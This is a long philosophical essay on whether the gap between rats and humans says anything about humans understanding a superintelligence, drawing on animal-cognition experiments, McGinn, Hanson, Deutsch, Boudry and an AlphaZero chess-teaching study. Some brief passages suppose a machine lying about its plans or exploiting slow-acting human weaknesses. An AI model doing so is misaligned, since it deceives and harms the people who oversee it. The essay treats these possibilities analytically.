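It is hard to tell whether an animal responds to number or to something that increases with it, since three pellets are also more food than two. *Disparate processing of numerosity and associated continuous magnitudes in rats* (2024) tested this with rats that had no earlier training in number. The rats learned to distinguish two sound pulses from three, relying mainly on the number of pulses, and they began to use number before other features of the sounds. When the researchers silenced the posterior parietal cortex, a part of the brain, the rats became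 worse at judging number specifically. The experiment is good evidence that rats notice small numbers. It probably doesn't end the debate about whether they have a sense of number, although the university's announcement, CityUHK's *Can animals count?* (2024), says it does. As *Continuous or discrete magnitudes?* points out, no one can make two sets that differ only in number.

None of this gets a rat close to the idea of a prime, which requires exact numbers and division. Being human isn't enough either. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Michael Frank and colleagues found that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects exactly while they could see it, but made errors when they had to remember it. An adult who had never learned to count would presumably fail in the prime-number maze too. Unlike a rat, though,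 she could be taught arithmetic, and after some years of it she would pass.

### Where rats keep up with people

Rats did better than people in at least one learning experiment. Ben Vermaercke and colleagues (2014) taught 16 rats and 24 humans to sort striped patterns into two categories, then tested them on new patterns. Rats and people did equally well when a simple rule was enough, such as sorting by stripe width alone. When the categories depended on width and tilt together, in a way that no simple rule captured, the rats did better. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the people looked too hard for an explicit rule and would probably have done better by trusting their instincts. The rats seem to have judged each new pattern by how closely it resembled the ones they already knew, without searching for a rule, which people find hard to stop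 doing.

Rats are also good at remembering where they have been. In a radial-arm maze, corridors spread out from a central platform, with food at the end of each one, so the best strategy is to enter every corridor once. An animal that chose at random among eight corridors would enter about five different ones in its first eight choices. David Olton and Robert Samuelson, who introduced the maze in 1976, found that trained rats entered more than seven. *Rats show up to 72 h of significant retention for spatial memory* found that rats still remembered something about their visits three days later.

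Mennenga, Baxter and colleagues (2014), in *Navigating to new frontiers in behavioral neuroscience*, built a human version in a university gymnasium. It was 13 metres across and had 11 arms, each with a fake banknote under a mat. The 157 participants had to collect all the notes without working their way round in order. They made few mistakes at first, but averaged about one wrong entry while looking for the tenth note and 2.7 while looking for the eleventh. Someone choosing arms at random would average about ten while looking for the last one. Rodents' errors on the task rise in a similar way.

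Mennenga and colleagues concluded that people could keep track of more maze arms than rodents can, although Boing Boing's *Are you smarter than a rat* (2015) reported that the people had done no better than rats. The researchers never ran the two species in the same maze. The rodents in their comparison swam through mazes with 8 or 12 arms. Gene Brewer, one of the researchers, told Boing Boing that it was "probably not a good idea" to infer that rats and people have similar cognitive abilities. The experiment supports his caution, because the participants' scores on a reading test, which the researchers used as a rough measure of general intelligence, did not predict how well they did in the maze. If intelligence makes little difference to people's performance, a rat's good score is weak evidence of its intelligence. However, the participants were all university students and may have been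 too alike for a difference to show.

Mice come even closer to people in a labyrinth that Caltech researchers built, where the shortest route to the reward requires six correct decisions. Their paper, *Mice can learn much faster than previously thought*, reports that graduate students who played a video-game version learned the route after about as many successes as the mice.

Rats can also follow a rule about the order of events. *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat* describes rats that smelled a list of odours and learned to pick the one that came third from the end. The odours were different each time, so the rats couldn't succeed by remembering that a particular smell meant food. Rats can therefore use a fairly abstract description like "third from the end", though almost certainly not "prime".

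### What rats learn about people

Annika Reinhold, Michael Brecht and colleagues (2019) played hide-and-seek with rats in their Berlin laboratory. Labroots' *Rats play hide-and-seek, and jump for joy when they win* (2019) reports that Reinhold started with six adolescent rats in a room of about 300 square feet, with boxes and obstacles to hide behind. She rewarded them with stroking, chasing and tickling instead of food. All six learned to look for her, and five also learned to hide. They could tell their role by whether she closed the starting box, and when hiding they kept quiet and preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones.

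The rats may have known what the experimenter could see, but rats also feel safer in dark, enclosed places and stay quiet when they hide from predators. In NeuroCure's *Rats play hide and seek*, Brecht leaves the question open, saying that researchers could use the game to find out whether, and how far, rats can take another player's perspective. The experiment does show that a rat can learn its part in a game with a person, switch between two roles and apparently enjoy playing.

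Rats can tell people apart. Hank Davis and colleagues found in *Preference for familiar humans by rats* (1997) that rats preferred a familiar handler to a stranger.

Other reactions to people require no learning about them. Sorge, Martin and Isbester (2014) found in *Olfactory exposure to males, including men, causes stress and related analgesia* that mice and rats showed less pain when a man was in the room than when a woman was. The men's smell caused so much stress that it suppressed the pain response, and a T-shirt that a man had worn produced the same effect. Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents* adds that male cats, dogs and guinea pigs also had this effect, while an animal's own male cage-mates did not. The rodents were responding to unfamiliar males of almost any kind, and nothing suggests they understood what a scientist was doing there. McGill University reports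 that the effect fades if the man stays in the room for a while before testing begins.

Wild rats tend to avoid new objects, and they eat only a little of an unfamiliar food. If it makes them ill within a few hours, they refuse it from then on. These habits made many early poisons ineffective, so since about 1950 exterminators have used anticoagulants, which take days to kill. A rat feels well after its first meals and keeps eating. A rat can learn to avoid a person who chases it and a trap that hurts it, but the bait works because someone studied how rats learn and chose a poison that acts too slowly for them to connect the illness with the food.

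### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli accepted that animals perceive relations between things, such as one object being larger than another or two objects looking the same, but argued that only humans can reason about relations between those relations. For example, to see what a pair of identical cups has in common with a pair of identical shoes, a person has to notice that the objects within each pair are the same.

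One experiment seemed to show baboons doing this. Joël Fagot, Edward Wasserman and Michael Young (2001) showed two baboons a display of 16 pictures, either all the same or all different. The baboons learned to pick whichever of two new displays had the same relation, even though it contained none of the original pictures. Penn and colleagues replied that a baboon could do this by estimating how varied each display looked and matching displays with similar variety. Information theorists measure variety as entropy, which is 0 bits for 16 identical pictures and 4 bits for 16 different ones, so the two displays are easy to distinguish. With two pictures, the difference is only 1 bit. If the baboons understood "same" and "different", two pictures should have been enough, but they did much worse when the displays contained fewer pictures. Fagot and colleagues had already concluded that entropy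 played a large part in the baboons' choices.

The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. Wasserman, one of the critics, argued that advanced abilities develop gradually from simpler ones. He and Young had already found that some university students respond to variety in much the same way as pigeons, so relying on variety doesn't cleanly separate animals from people. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie accepted that there was a large gap but attributed much of it to language. Children get better at matching relations when they learn words for them, and chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can match pairs by their relation. If Gentner and Christie are right, part of the gap comes from what humans have invented and taught one another.

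Later experiments have made it harder to draw a line between humans and other animals. In 2011 Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that 6 out of 29 baboons learned to match pairs of shapes by relation (same or different) after thousands of trials. In 2015 Anna Smirnova, Wasserman and colleagues trained two hooded crows to match identical items, and the crows then matched pairs by relation without further training. These results are good evidence against an absolute barrier between humans and all other animals, but the experiments were small, and 23 baboons failed a task that most human adults would understand from one sentence of instruction.

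The evidence for rats is weaker than for baboons or crows. Language Log's *The texture of time* describes a 2008 study by Robin Murphy and colleagues in which rats learned rules about patterns of tones. The rats learned to expect food after, for example, high-low-high but not after high-high-low or low-high-high, and they applied the rule to new tones. But high-low-high is the only one of the three in which no tone immediately repeats, so a rat could succeed by noticing repetition. Repetition is an ordinary relation between two neighbouring sounds, so this explanation fits Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's account.

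Rats did worse on a test called the Shanks–Darby procedure. In this test, signals A and B each lead to food when they appear alone but not when they appear together, while C and D lead to food together but not alone. After enough examples, people tend to work out that a combination has the opposite result to its parts. If they then learn that E and F each lead to food, they expect no food from the two together. Rats and pigeons expect food, because the combination resembles its parts. In the original experiments, people who had learned the examples less well also judged by resemblance. Since only some people found the rule, and only after learning the examples well, the difference between people and rats looks more like one of degree than Penn and colleagues allow, although no rat in the comparison found the rule.

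### What brain size explains

A rat has about 200 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, or 430 times as many. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues got these figures by dissolving brains into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. The cerebral cortex alone has about 31 million neurons in a rat and 16 billion in a person, roughly 500 times as many.

We can infer very little from these ratios about what a rat can understand. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person has. A honeybee has only about a million neurons, yet bees can learn to choose whichever of two stimuli matches one they have just seen. According to Language Log, bees that learned this with colours could also do it with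 striped patterns, without further training.

Neuron counts also can't explain differences between people with similar brains. Humans 50,000 years ago probably had about as many neurons as we do, but nobody had yet worked out what a prime number was. That discovery may require more neurons than a rat has, but we can't tell from the count alone which ideas an animal can learn or how much teaching it would need.

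### A rat and its researcher

A researcher feeds a laboratory rat every morning, runs it through a maze and plans to kill it on Friday to examine its brain. The rat understands her, up to a point, in some of the five senses of "understand" that apply to a superintelligence.

A rat can predict some of a researcher's actions. After a few weeks, it may expect food when she opens the cage and a chase when she reaches out to play. More training would improve these predictions as long as her behaviour followed a pattern the rat could detect, but it wouldn't help the rat predict actions that depended on an email from her supervisor.

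The rat's grasp of her effects is much patchier. It can learn that her arrival leads to food, because the food comes soon afterward every day, but it can't learn from experience that she will kill it on Friday, because that will happen only once. More time would make matters worse, since every safe morning would strengthen its expectation of another. A longer life might help with events that recur, but even though rats are very good at learning about food, they can fail to connect anticoagulant bait with effects that appear days later.

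There is no good evidence that rats understand people's reasons. A rat might learn that a researcher goes to a cupboard before she feeds it, and perhaps even that she wants something from the cupboard. But she puts the rat in a maze to test a hypothesis and publish a paper. To understand that, the rat would need the ideas of a hypothesis and a reader, and she has no way to explain either to it. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a rat would acquire these ideas through repetition. The experiments also can't show whether the main obstacle is the rat's lack of language or some other feature of its mind, because no one can give a rat language and see what changes.

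The rat also knows almost nothing about her general design. It can treat her as a large, warm animal with a familiar smell that is sometimes dangerous and sometimes fun. This description is true and useful, but it leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes her from a friendly dog. After long experience with many people, the rat might learn that some are gentler than others without learning what people in general are trying to do.

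The rat and the experimenter may have more feelings in common than the rest of the comparison suggests. Both are mammals, and hunger, fear and play may feel partly alike to both. But having a similar feeling is different from knowing that someone else has it, and hide-and-seek experiments have not yet shown that a rat thinks about the experimenter's point of view. More games might show whether it does, but they wouldn't teach the rat what it is like to worry about a deadline.

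## Does the gap between rats and humans tell us about the gap between humans and superintelligence?

Rats can't understand most of what people do, so perhaps people couldn't understand most of what a superintelligence would do. Writers usually offer this comparison as an illustration, but it also contains an argument with three premises:

1. Rats can't understand people, because people are so much more intelligent.
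2. A superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above rats.
3. No mind can understand a mind that far above it.

If all three are true, people couldn't understand a superintelligence.

The first premise is true of people's reasons and their general design, though rats can predict some of what people do. The word "because" is less certain, since rats also lack a language in which anyone could explain things to them. The second premise can be true by definition, since Chalmers defined superintelligence with much the same comparison, using a mouse instead of a rat. But a definition can't settle whether understanding is possible across such a gap, so the argument depends almost entirely on the third premise.

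The third premise assumes that equal gaps have equal effects, but they often don't. Warming ice from −30 to −20 °C leaves it as ice, while warming it from −5 to 5 °C turns it into water. If the difference between rats and people is like melting, a superintelligence might differ from us only as warm water differs from cold. But water also boils, and someone who had only seen ice melt couldn't tell whether another change lay ahead.

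### Limits that evolution may have left

Most defences of the third premise start from biology. Chomsky considers it a truism that some things lie beyond human understanding. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also keep it from growing wings, and he expects the mental abilities people are born with to exclude others in the same way. A question that one species can never answer may be easy for another. For example, people need instruments to match the navigation that ants and bees do by instinct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) named the general idea "epistemic boundedness" in *The Modularity of Mind*, meaning that the make-up of the human mind limits which problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know.

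The philosopher Colin McGinn defined a more exact term, cognitive closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Closure is relative if some other kind of mind could understand the theory, and absolute if no possible mind could. The rat argument requires relative closure, because it concerns thoughts that a superintelligence can have and people can't.

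McGinn's clearest example is an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, so it could never think of an atom. It could still notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls when it gets hotter, and it might wonder forever why. A mind can therefore recognise a problem that it can never solve. It may also fail to notice the problem at all, as a rat presumably does with prime numbers.

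People wouldn't easily accept that they were closed to something, even if it were true. McGinn expects them to try to think of the missing idea, fail, and conclude that there was nothing to think of. So the feeling that we could understand anything, given a good enough explanation, is weak evidence that we could.

McGinn's own candidate for a problem that people can't solve is how the brain produces consciousness. People can examine their experiences by introspection, but this reveals nothing about the brain. They can examine the brain with their senses, but the senses present it as an object in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems to explain an experience. McGinn believes there is a natural explanation, but that humans can't form the concepts needed to understand it.

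Even if McGinn is right, his example doesn't support the rat argument, because he says a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't solve the problem. Our descendants might have enormous frontal lobes and be just as baffled if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. The limit comes from the kind of mind people have, not from how intelligent they are, so a superintelligence might share it. A differently built mind might not, even if it were no more intelligent than a person.

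The biological argument also doesn't show where the limits of human minds are, though it makes it very likely that they exist. A superintelligence might spend its time designing power stations and medicines, using ideas well within those limits. To reach the argument's conclusion, someone would have to show that the ideas behind the machine's behaviour lie beyond them. Inherited limits also don't always limit what people achieve, since people cross oceans by air without having wings.

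### Ants giving instructions to people

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes a gap of this kind and imagines that ants have somehow made people serve them. He writes short fictional memoirs by these people, who carry out the ants' wishes as the ants themselves would understand them.

In the first memoir, people build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. When the ants begin to die of a disease, nobody helps, because the people have learned only the tasks that ants can conceive of and know nothing about infection. In the second, people can act more freely, and they get satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants to spear them, but some of the anteaters eat many ants before they are killed.

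In other memoirs, restrictions on what people may do are meant to prevent this. In one, people can use their scientific knowledge but take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a council of people debates what ants would want if they understood as much as people do. It decides to send some ants away at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop faster.

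Conitzer concludes that a superintelligence would probably have options to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best". He can't give a direct example, because any option he could describe would be one that a person had thought of.

The anteater farms show how a prediction based on a mind's goals can be correct and still mislead. If the ants knew exactly what satisfied people, they could predict that people would kill many anteaters near the colonies. They would be right, and would probably welcome the killing, but they wouldn't foresee that people would breed the anteaters first. Bostrom's prediction about a machine that wants park benches could mislead in the same way. The machine would make the benches, but it might also do things nobody had thought to ask about.

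The thought experiment can't show that people would be in the ants' position, and Conitzer doesn't claim that it does. He accepts that critics may object to the comparison, but uses it because it suits his purpose. He also suspects that many researchers who work on controlling AI have a more modest machine in mind, such as one that is far better than people at some things, or one that imitates them very well without much understanding.

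Another difference is that people, unlike ants, can ask about things they don't understand. They can ask a machine whether its plan includes anything they would object to if they understood the plan, even if they have no idea what that might be. The machine might lie, or its answer might be too simple to be useful, but people would at least have a way to find out that they were missing something.

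### A line that people may already have crossed

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson used a related difference to attack the third premise. He wrote that goldfish don't understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. In his view, a mind's ability to understand the general nature of another mind depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. If so, the important difference is the capacity for abstract thought, which people already have and a superintelligence would share.

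Hanson supported this with theories of language, logic and computation, which sharply distinguish general systems from very restricted ones. Suppose a machine checks whether the brackets in a formula match, but can keep track of only ten open brackets. It will fail when eleven are open at once, however much time it has. With a counter that can go as high as necessary, it can check a formula of any length. Computer scientists know of several such steps, each of which lets machines solve problems that simpler ones cannot. The most capable kind of machine that anyone knows how to build is the ordinary programmable computer, given as much memory as it needs.

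Sullivan made a similar comparison in the same exchange. He thought the difference between a person and a superintelligence might be like that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, or between a slow processor and a fast one. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch. He saw no evidence that anything is to people as a computer is to a wristwatch, and thought believing in such a thing was closer to religious faith.

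One of Hanson's examples is weaker than the rest. He claimed that some "really stupid" computer programs could already understand almost anything that people explained to them in enough detail, and that programs such as Cyc, a large collection of common-sense facts written in a logical language, needed less explanation. Programmers could put a statement about grief into such a program, and the program could draw conclusions from it, but it is much less clear that the program would understand grief. Being able to express an idea may not be enough to understand it, in which case people might be able to write down a superintelligence's ideas without understanding them.

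His example of quantum computers was better evidence. Nothing in ordinary life prepared researchers for the ideas involved, but they learned a great deal within a few years of taking them seriously. He also pointed out that groups of people understand and manage systems too complex for any one of them. For example, probably no single engineer understands every part of an airliner.

The line may also be less sharp in animals than in machines. The experiments in which crows and some baboons matched pairs by relation suggest that abstract thought comes in degrees. If so, people may have much more of the same ability rather than a new kind of ability, and levels above the human one may be possible.

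Hanson's argument is still a good reply to anyone who relies only on rats or goldfish. He plausibly explains why those animals fail to understand people, and his explanation doesn't apply to people. But he hasn't shown that the threshold he explains is the last one.

### Above us in what?

The second premise requires some way of measuring how far apart two minds are. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) doubts that there is one. He argues that if intelligence were a single quantity, scientists should be able to rank parrots, octopuses, horses and gorillas by intelligence, but they have no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that differ from ours in many directions, instead of a single kind that ranks above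 us.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain why intelligence is so difficult to measure. They define it as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a person scores 100 in mathematics and 100 in reading faces, while a machine scores 1,000 and 50. The machine is more than five times as intelligent as the person if we average the scores, but only half as intelligent if we count just the weaker ability.

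So "as far above us as we are above rats" has no definite meaning, even if we measure the gap in neurons. A person has about 430 times as many neurons as a rat, so a machine that far above us would need the equivalent of 37 trillion, but nobody could infer from that figure what the machine would understand.

The argument doesn't really need a single scale, though. A mind that was better than people at everything would rank above them however we weighted the abilities. Kelly thinks such a machine is impossible because engineering trade-offs always prevent one design from being best at everything. That is a good objection to a single mechanism with limited resources, but a data centre can run a chess program and a translation program side by side. The machine also might not have to be better at everything. If people can't follow its plan for the economy, being better at reading faces may not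 help them.

AI may even look harder to understand if we abandon the idea of a ladder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They write that people find it hard to understand even an octopus's goals, because its life is so different from ours. AI is stranger still, because it has no body like an animal's and evolution didn't shape it, so people may more easily fail to see what it is doing.

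Octopus minds are hard for people to understand, yet hardly anyone would call octopuses more intelligent than people, so at least some of the difficulty in understanding another mind has nothing to do with its being more intelligent. This is encouraging, because people can study strange minds by experiment. Image-recognition programs, for example, sometimes mislabel a picture after someone changes it too slightly for a person to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people can't see. Some critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. The researchers found the patterns without being able to see them, using a kind of experiment that rats can't run on people.

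### Understanding given unlimited time

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hanson and argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any mind can. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people could use computers to make up for that. If he is right, there is no second threshold, and the third premise is false for people.

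The theory of computation gives some support to this idea of universality. Any ordinary computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with enough paper can also carry out a program's instructions by hand. So if a superintelligence is a program, a person could in principle work through every step of its thinking.

Kelly objects that no real machine or person has unlimited time or memory. If a superintelligence proved something in a billion steps, a person reading one step a second would need about 32 years without a break, or 95 years at eight hours a day. Even the home graphics card that reached Moravec's figure for the brain does about 100 trillion operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need more than three million years to repeat one second of its work.

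Sharing the work saves time but doesn't help with understanding. A thousand people could check the billion steps in less than twelve days of continuous reading. Each would know that their thousandth of the proof was correct, and together they would know that the conclusion was true, but perhaps none of them would know why. The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980, that someone can run a program by hand without understanding what it does. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, although he doesn't understand a word of the language.

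Whether people can understand a long piece of reasoning depends on whether it has a short explanation. Adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one per second, would also take about 32 years. But pairing 1 with 1,000,000,000, 2 with 999,999,999 and so on gives 500 million pairs that each add up to 1,000,000,001. The total is therefore 500,000,000,500,000,000, and a schoolchild can understand why.

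Some reasoning may have no short version. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that some theorems have extremely long proofs under one set of rules and much shorter ones under a stronger set. So a superintelligence might find concepts that shorten a billion-step proof to a page, and then teach them to people. It might also reach a conclusion that has no short proof. Its only advantage over us might then be that it could work through the billion steps in a moment and remember them all.

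Chomsky has a different objection to Deutsch. He accepts that people may go on finding better explanations forever, but he points out that something infinite can still have limits. The whole numbers, for example, go on forever but never include one-half. Similarly, people might find infinitely many explanations and still never find the one they needed.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that human progress has no end. It is less effective against the argument from universality, because a universal computer can run every ordinary program, not just infinitely many. But Deutsch's claim is about understanding, which the theorem about programs doesn't cover. His argument also requires that a person who can carry out any procedure can form any concept, and nobody has proved that.

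### Tools, and theories that nobody can picture

People rarely have to rely on their brains alone. In *Human intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that writers who stress the limits of the human mind tend to overlook this, and he later developed the argument with Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but instruments convert it into something visible. No scientist can keep the whole climate in mind, so scientists build mathematical models and run them on computers. Most importantly, people share what they learn, so a scientist can begin where earlier ones stopped.

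Boudry imagines extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. They would have found humans with no writing, no mathematics and almost no true beliefs about the stars or disease, and might have concluded that these apes could never understand most of the universe. They would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since. No rat population has made comparable progress, which is perhaps the best evidence that people differ from rats in the way that matters.

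He also distinguishes between finding a theory and making sense of it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a computer works out that the answer to the ultimate question of life is 42, but nobody knows what this means. Physicists may be in a slightly similar position with quantum mechanics. They use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but many admit that they can't picture what it describes. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues against McGinn that a theory can feel impossible to make sense of even if humans are able to reach it.

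Chomsky thinks that physicists settled for this kind of understanding long ago. Galileo thought that people understood something in nature only if they could build a machine that worked the same way. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, which Newton himself considered absurd. Physicists never found a mechanical explanation. They accepted a theory they could understand even though they couldn't understand the world it described, and after a few generations this no longer seemed strange.

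The history of gravity also supports Boudry. More than two centuries after Newton, Einstein explained gravity through the curvature of space and time, without one body acting directly on another at a distance. Chomsky could reply that most people can't picture curved space-time either. But physicists can explain, teach and use it, so they can do far more with it than rats can with prime numbers.

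Boudry argues that anyone who claims people will never answer a question must show that no combination of tools would bring them any closer to the answer. That seems fair for a question like consciousness, where people can wait. It is too demanding for superintelligence, because an explanation may come too late to be useful. If a machine is going to change the power grid on Tuesday and its engineers need forty years to understand why, they are no better off on Tuesday than if they could never understand it.

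Boudry suggests that the limits of understanding may be more like a swamp than a wall. People would progress more and more slowly but never have to stop. This probably describes how people would study a superintelligence better than McGinn's closure does, though they could still fall further behind it every year.

### Could there be another threshold?

Even if people can grasp any idea with enough time, a mind above another threshold might grasp in seconds some ideas that would take a person more than a lifetime. What might such a threshold consist of?

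The gap between humans and superintelligence probably wouldn't come from a new kind of computing. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer could solve the same problems eventually. Nobody knows how to build a machine that solves a problem no ordinary computer ever could.

In an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, Sullivan also argued that starting with more knowledge wouldn't put a machine beyond human understanding. He imagined a being that found our most advanced theorems obvious because they were built into its mind. He wrote that dogs probably have some built-in sense of number but can't reason beyond it, whereas people have worked out theories of infinite numbers that aren't built into their brains. He thought the new being would start further ahead and explore faster, but that a patient, open-minded person could still learn whatever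 it found.

A more plausible candidate is the number of ideas a mind can consider at once. People can keep only a handful in mind. Four ideas form six pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. A person could write down every pair and compare them one by one, yet still miss a pattern that appears only when they are all considered together. Similarly, a reader who forgets the beginning of every sentence before reaching the end may know all the words and still not understand the book.

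This would be only a difference of degree, like the one in Sullivan's own example. But 16 megabytes is 4,096 times as much as 4 kilobytes, and a difference that large can matter a great deal. Whether it prevents understanding depends on how often a good summary can replace the details. A summary often can in mathematics, but perhaps less often in politics or biology, where thousands of small causes may matter.

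McGinn comes closest to describing a different kind of mind. People seem to form their concepts of numbers without relying much on perception or introspection. He imagines a mind that forms all its concepts this way, including those of the brain and of experience, and suggests that such a mind might easily see how the two are connected. But he can describe this mind only in outline, and thinks it would be very different from any we can readily make sense of. He also gives no reason to expect that engineers trying to build more intelligent machines would produce such a mind.

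So nobody seems to have described a second threshold clearly enough to test whether it exists. This is some evidence against the idea that it does, because people can often describe their own limits. They know, for example, that other animals can see colours they can't. But it is weaker evidence than it would be in most disputes, because people above one threshold might be unable to describe the next. Boudry cites Daniel Dennett's point that a dog can't understand the question of whether there is a largest prime number, while people can ask questions and keep refining them. This is a good point, but it covers only the questions people have been able to ask, and they would not be aware of any others.

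Conitzer considers the possibility that AI won't understand much more than people can. He finds it implausible that human intelligence is already close to a maximum, because humans appeared so recently. He takes more seriously the idea that culture will let people keep learning more, but sees no reason to be confident that they could eventually understand everything important. He notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it.

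A defender of the third premise would have to name an ability that a superintelligence would have and that people would lack even with tools, teachers and many years of study, and then show that the machine's reasons depended on it. Deutsch's supporters would have to show that a superintelligence's important ideas always have explanations short enough for people to follow before the ideas stop mattering. Neither side has done this. Hanson and Boudry have the stronger argument about whether people could ever understand, but they offer much less on how long it would take.

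### What carries over from the rat

The rat comparison is more informative about some of the five senses of "understanding a mind" than about others. It adds little to what chess already shows about predicting actions, because a person can fail to predict a better player's moves even when both can form the same concepts. It is also a poor guide to whether people could follow a superintelligence's reasons, because a rat has no language and no teacher, while people have language and would have a teacher if the machine was willing to explain itself.

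The comparison between rats and humans tells us little about whether people could understand the general design of a superintelligent mind, because people build AI systems and can examine them, whereas rats didn't build people. People might lose that advantage after many generations of machines designing other machines. They probably wouldn't know what it is like to be a superintelligence, but bats are a better example of this than rats. McGinn says that people's failure to grasp a bat's experience of sonar has nothing to do with how complicated the experience is.

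The comparison with rats is most useful for thinking about how a superintelligence could affect people. Rats fail to predict that anticoagulant bait will harm them mainly because exterminators chose a poison that acts too slowly for rats to connect it with the food, not because poison is too advanced an idea. People have similar weaknesses. Asbestos often causes disease only decades after someone breathes it in, and builders kept using it long after the first deaths, although everyone involved could have understood the explanation. A machine that had studied people closely might find many such weaknesses, and it could exploit them using only ideas that people can understand.

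## Can people understand what AI systems already do better than they do?

Some machines already outperform people in particular fields, so researchers can test whether people can learn from those machines. Programs have long beaten the best human players at chess and Go. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations.

This evidence is only partial, because none of these systems is strongly superhuman in Vinge's sense. A chess program, for example, is better than people at only one game. If people can learn from it, a machine can surpass them in one field and still be intelligible, but they might be unable to learn from a mind that surpassed them in everything. Failures to understand a machine's work are also ambiguous, because the work may be beyond people or may just not have been explained yet.

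### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The ideas that matter in such positions are probably ones the program learned late in training.

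AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, and its neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it had explored and rejected. They searched for weights on these numbers that gave each position in the preferred continuation a higher score than the matching position in a rejected one. Suppose a tiny network represents the preferred position as (4, 1, 2) and the rejected one as (1, 1, 3). Weights of (1, 0, 0) give scores of 4 and 1, so the first number may represent whatever made the preferred continuation better. The search favours weights that are mostly zero, which keeps each candidate idea simple.

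Many of these candidates are ideas that players already know, or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tested whether each idea could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept an idea only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's responses to AlphaZero's own games than from its responses to human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

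The grandmasters were among the strongest players in the world, and three of them had ratings above 2700. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations but no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four players improved after the lesson, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. These are rough estimates, because each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. The first went from 0 correct answers to 5, the second from 4 to 7, the third from 3 to 5 and the fourth from 6 to 7. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

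The new puzzles may also have been easier, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. When the researchers made this comparison with neural networks, a network trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games also improved, though much less. Some of the grandmasters' gains may therefore come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

The players' comments are better evidence that they learned something specific. In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepares to advance the pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king. After studying AlphaZero's calculations, a grandmaster could explain what the preparatory move was for, but still called the pawn advance "not natural". This player had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four puzzles, and then found it in two of four new puzzles based on the same idea.

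Another idea, which involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material, was harder to teach. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players fell back on familiar strategies. AlphaZero never learned the rules that human players learn, such as bringing the king to safety early, and it weighs the same considerations differently.

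If that is right, these ideas are mostly new combinations of things grandmasters already understand, such as space and king safety. This fits Hanson's view that a mind capable of abstract thought can learn what a better mind knows. But the method could find only ideas that took the form of simple weights. The filters kept only those that an earlier version of the program could learn from examples, so the ideas hardest to teach may never have reached the grandmasters.

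### How professional Go changed

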